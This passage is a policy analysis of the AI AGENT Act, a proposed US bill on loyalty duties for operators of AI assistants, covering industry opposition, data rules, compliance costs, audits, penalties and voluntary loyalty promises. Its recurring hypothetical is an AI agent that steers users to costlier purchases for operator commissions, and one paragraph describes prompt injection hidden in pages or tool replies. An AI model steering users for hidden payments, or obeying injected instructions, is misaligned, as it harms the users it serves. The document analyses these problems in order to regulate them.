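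Warner's AI AGENT Act faces political obstacles. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that senators have revived a bill to stop large platforms discriminating against outside services, after earlier versions died amid strong opposition from technology companies. Industry groups argue that the revived bill would hurt consumers and single out successful businesses, according to the Miami Herald. The AI AGENT Act would also force platforms to admit rivals, so it may attract the same opponents even if nobody objects to its loyalty duties. In October 2026 a Republican objection blocked a Warner bill on AI safety (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

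### Would users lose free assistants?

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and user profiles, and to push operators towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Some people who now use a free assistant might not be able to afford a paid one.

The ban on harmful steering is a weak basis for this objection. In the basic flood-record case, users would save money by paying the operator its $1 directly, and the draft expressly lets operators charge users. Commissions that do no harm, as in Variant A, could probably continue.

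The objection is stronger against the data rule. A custodial user agent could not use a person's data for advertising, even with that person's consent. An operator therefore could not fund a free shopping assistant by using customers' purchases to choose advertisements for them, even if the customers preferred that to paying a fee. Stanford's informed-consent rule would allow this. The consent would need to be separate from the general terms, or operators could make it a routine click at sign-up.

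### Can anyone define a user's interests?

Goodman points out that shoppers weigh quality, status, ethics and appearance as well as price, and that an AI agent may have to infer which matters most. A plausible but mistaken inference may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

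A single booking may not show whether the assistant made an honest mistake. Many bookings can provide better evidence, because honest mistakes should favour the operator's partners no more often than comparable sellers. If the expensive hotels it books are usually partners, the operator needs to explain why. A preference learned in training could produce the same pattern, but the operator would then have reason to correct it.

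Congress could also avoid much of the vagueness by regulating payments directly. It could bar operators from accepting money for an assistant's choice, or require them to pass the money to the user, and nobody would have to identify the best hotel. Such a rule would also cover Variant A, which the bill's harm-based prohibitions probably do not. However, it would forbid some commissions that help fund a service and hurt nobody.

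### Would the rules favour large companies?

Warner's office says the bill would let startups compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. Registration, record-keeping and security reviews could have the opposite effect, because part of their cost is the same for operators of any size. If compliance costs $300,000 a year, an operator with 10 million users pays three cents per user, while one with 30,000 users pays $10 per user.

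Access to large platforms may be worth the burden of compliance for a startup, and self-attestation would make registration easy. The central duty would also be light for an operator that earns no commissions, since it would have few conflicts to manage. However, the draft defines "provider" too broadly by including people who run an AI agent only for themselves. Read literally, it would require a hobbyist to register with the FTC before their own program could use a platform's interface. Exempting these people would not harm users, because no separate operator is involved.

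### Can regulators check compliance?

Goodman thinks the technology to govern AI agents as the draft requires does not yet exist. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted, and when several AI agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Goodman does not think this rules out the draft, because a legal requirement can push companies and researchers to develop better methods if the government has the capacity to support that work.

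The difficulty is smaller for operators' financial ties than for AI behaviour in general, because contracts and randomised audits provide evidence that does not depend on the model's explanation. But the audits need the operator's cooperation, so the draft's instruction that the FTC "regularly assess compliance" would be more useful if it gave auditors an explicit right to run them.

The duties would also do little about sellers who try to influence an assistant directly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that if assistants ignore ordinary advertising, sellers will write content to influence them. Some may use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a page or tool reply so that a model follows them. An operator that failed to guard against this might breach its duty of care, but it would not be disloyal if it gained nothing.

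Goodman also worries about the regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC under closer political control could use registration to reward or punish particular companies. Giving courts a quick way to review refusals, or letting states enforce the duties too, would reduce that risk.

### Does existing law already cover the problem?

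The basic flood-record case is probably an unfair practice under current law, so opponents can reasonably ask what a new statute would add. They could also point out that the FTC has brought few cases about AI products, which may mean it should first use the powers it has.

Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that those cases did not address the conflicts between companies and users, though they accept that the conflicts could support an unfairness claim. With a statute, the FTC would not have to prove each element of unfairness again for each new kind of assistant, and the law would allow penalties for a first offence. Honest operators would also know in advance what they may not do. The case for the current bill is weaker in Variant A, where the operator would probably keep the $1 under both existing consumer law and the bill.

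### Enforcement when each loss is small and hidden

Private lawsuits are unlikely to be enough to deter operators, as Genasci Smith and colleagues accept, so deterrence would depend largely on the FTC and on an operator's chance of being caught. Suppose an operator earns $2 million in commissions from two million users, and the FTC has a 10% chance of discovering the scheme. An average penalty of $10 per user, or $20 million, would only cancel the expected profit. If the chance of discovery were 1%, it would take $100 per user. Counting each user as a separate violation makes penalties this large possible.

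Detecting violations matters as much as the size of the fine. The draft lets users, large platforms and custodial user agents complain to the FTC. It omits ordinary sellers, although the seller of the independent database that charges $2 would have more reason than any user to investigate why an assistant keeps choosing a $5 rival. Adding sellers would have little downside, as long as the FTC remembered that they also have an interest in accusing competitors.

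The Stanford researchers would require companies to report incidents in which an AI agent caused financial damage, acted without authority or seriously departed from instructions. A $5 flood record bought within a $10 limit might not look like an incident, so a reporting rule should also count repeated small losses with a common cause.

The draft's ban on waivers protects the duties but does not mention clauses that require arbitration or bar group lawsuits. If Congress added a right to sue, it would need to address such clauses expressly, or most users could not afford to use that right.

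### Promises that operators could make now

An operator can promise loyalty without a statute. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School where lawyers, technologists and consumer advocates discussed how such a promise might work. In their example, a man asks an AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare dishwashers by his criteria, while a disloyal one might favour whichever manufacturer paid its provider the most.

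Diana Stern, a technology lawyer, wrote that a company could act as a fiduciary, accept limited duties as a contractor, or supply a tool and leave all the risk with the user. Consumer Reports suggests that promising to act as a fiduciary could attract customers who want an assistant they can trust, although supplying a tool may seem safest for the company.

That commercial advantage depends on users being able to tell which promises are true. If they cannot, a company that refuses commissions and charges $5 a month may lose customers to a free one that makes the same promise but secretly takes commissions.

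Independent testing could help. Workshop participants proposed auditing AI agents and testing them in simulated markets, and Consumer Reports said it was exploring prototype tests to measure loyalty and make it visible to ordinary users. Operators seeking certification might give testers the access they need in exchange for a public result.

A promise such as "We put you first" would be hard to enforce, and a user in Variant A who proved a breach would have lost no money. A better promise would say that the operator accepts no payment connected with the assistant's choices and will pay the user any it receives. The flood-record user could then claim the $1 under the contract, even if a court found that the operator was neither an agent nor a fiduciary. The promise should also let an outside auditor inspect the operator's contracts, and it should require notice before the terms change, so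 that the operator cannot withdraw the promise as soon as a partner offers enough money.
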